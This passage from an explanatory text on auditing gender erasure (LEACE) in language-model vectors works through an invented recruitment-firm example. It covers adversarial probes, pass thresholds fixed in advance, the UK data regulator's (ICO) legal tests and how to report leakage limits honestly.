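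The thresholds differ too. The ICO doesn't count an educated guess about someone's identity as a disclosure of personal data, whereas an erasure audit measures how good educated guesses about an attribute are. The ICO treats inferences about identifiable people separately. For example, if someone infers a homeowner's income from the price of the house, the inferred income is personal data even if it is wrong.

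An auditor can still use both standards, for different decisions. The legal test helps the auditor decide who might realistically obtain the answers, the vectors or the weights. After that, the adaptive-attack standard is the better guide to how hard to attack, because an owner can control what a recipient gets but usually not which classifier the recipient trains on it. The main exception is a classifier that the owner runs itself, which the auditor can test directly.

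### A firm that releases more over time

Suppose a recruitment firm has trained its own language model to encode biographies as 768-dimensional vectors. The firm uses LEACE to remove gender from the vectors, then uses a linear head to decide whether to recommend each applicant for an interview. At first it releases only the head's recommendations, then it shares vectors with a partner, and finally it publishes the weights. All the numbers are invented.

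At first, clients see only a yes or no for each applicant. The adversary is a client who tries to guess an applicant's gender from that answer. To test this, the auditor runs the system on 5,000 women and 5,000 men whose biographies were not used to fit the eraser or the head. The system passes if the entire 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two "yes" rates is within 5 percentage points of zero.

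The system recommends 31% of the men and 29% of the women. The interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 3.8 points, so the system passes. If the difference were 3.8 points and both genders were equally common, a client who guessed "man" for everyone the system recommends and "woman" for everyone else would be right only 51.9% of the time.

Clients also know which job each applicant wants, so the auditor has to repeat the count for each job. The result covers only one yes/no answer per applicant. If the firm also showed the head's numerical score, clients could choose their own cut-offs, and Ravfogel and colleagues' guarantee for yes/no predictions would no longer apply. If the firm gave answers for ten jobs, each applicant could receive any of 1,024 patterns of answers, some of which might reveal gender.

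Later, the firm wants to give a partner the erased vectors of 50,000 applicants, along with the job each one wants. The partner already knows the gender of 2,000 of these applicants. The adversary is now a nonlinear attacker with side information.

The auditor trains logistic regressions, neural networks and kernel classifiers on 2,000 labelled applicants, and adds attacks designed for LEACE. It also trains them on 10,000, in case the partner later learns the gender of more applicants. It chooses the best attacker on a second group of people and scores it on a third. The erasure passes only if the attacker's average AUROC for gender among applicants for the same job, including its whole confidence interval, is below 0.55. The same attackers must succeed on the original vectors, because otherwise a low score might only mean they are weak.

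The attackers reach 0.98 on the original vectors. After LEACE, logistic regression reaches only 0.52, but a neural network reaches 0.84, so the auditor rejects the release. The earlier pass still holds for clients who see only the answers, but it was not evidence about the vectors, because the head uses only one of their 768 directions.

He and colleagues suggest that owners worried about nonlinear attackers use either a nonlinear eraser that targets leakage among people with the same task label or a control outside the vectors, such as restricted access or a data-use agreement. Suppose the firm finds a nonlinear eraser that lowers the best attacker's AUROC to 0.53, with an interval from 0.518 to 0.542. The vectors now pass. But if the firm also uses the new eraser for its own service, the head receives different inputs, so the auditor has to repeat the first test.

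Finally, the firm plans to publish the encoder, the eraser and the head, so the adversary would be able to remove or retrain any of them. The auditor starts by deleting the eraser and training a probe on the encoder's output. The probe reaches 0.98, the same as on the original vectors, so the release fails the audit before the auditor retrains the encoder.

If the firm instead trained the encoder itself to leave gender out, the auditor would have to retrain it within a fixed budget and compare it with a control model that never learned gender. The encoder would pass, for that budget only, if the share of gender information recovered for new people stayed within a set limit.

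Publication would also undermine the second pass, even though the partner's vectors stay the same. The auditor assumed that the partner had at most 10,000 labelled examples, but with the encoder and the eraser, the partner could turn any public biography into another example. The auditor would then have to repeat the attacks with far more data.

The partner could also run applicants' public biographies through the published model and look for matching vectors. If two biographies rarely produce the same vector, a match usually identifies the applicant, and the pronouns in the biography reveal the applicant's gender. None of the classifiers in the second test performs this matching. The legal tests for identification also apply directly to this attack. The ICO advises organisations to reassess the risk before they give new recipients access.

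The count of yes/no answers is still valid for someone who has only the answer, even if they now know how the head works.

### What a verdict should include

The firm had to set its limit of 0.55 before seeing the results, because otherwise it could have chosen a limit that its eraser happened to meet. He and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and decision rules before their main experiment. For the face photographs, they also left 80% of the people out of all exploratory work. They couldn't do the same for the chest X-rays because their exploratory runs had already used them.

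A limit on acceptable leakage also differs from the smallest leak that a test can detect. He and colleagues estimated the noise in their attacks at 0.023 above chance for the faces and 0.078 for the chest X-rays. If the firm's test were as noisy as the X-ray attacks, detecting no leak would not show that the AUROC was below 0.55.

The next table is a report on the vectors for the partner, after the firm changed its eraser:

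| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Eraser | Nonlinear eraser with its version and settings, fitted on 40,000 applicants |
| Data | Vectors from the encoder's last layer; 10,000 test applicants, half of them women, with no overlap with the data for fitting the eraser or for training and choosing attackers |
| What the adversary saw | The erased vector and the job each applicant wanted |
| When it was trained | After erasure, on erased vectors |
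| Family and budget | Logistic regression, neural networks, kernel classifiers and two attacks designed for this eraser; 2,000 or 10,000 labelled applicants; 50 settings for each type of attacker |
| Pass condition | Average AUROC within jobs below 0.55, including the 95% interval; fixed before the test |
| Result | 0.53 (0.518 to 0.542); between 0.51 and 0.54 for individual jobs |
| Comparisons | 0.98 for the same attackers on the original vectors; 0.71 for a guess from the job alone, across all applicants |
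| Task performance | Recommendations agree with recruiters' decisions for 81% of applicants before erasure and 79% after |
| Adversaries not tested | Anyone with more labelled applicants, the encoder or the eraser; anyone who wants to infer another attribute; classifiers that the partner trains for its own tasks |

He and colleagues recommend reporting the results for individual jobs and the guess from the job alone. Task performance also belongs in the report, because vectors that are useless for the task can pass every attack.

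A short public statement should include the same limits. The firm could write this instead of claiming that it has removed gender: "Attackers who saw the erased vectors and the job, and trained on up to 10,000 labelled applicants, reached an AUROC of 0.53 when predicting gender among applicants for the same job. We did not test attackers who have our encoder or eraser."
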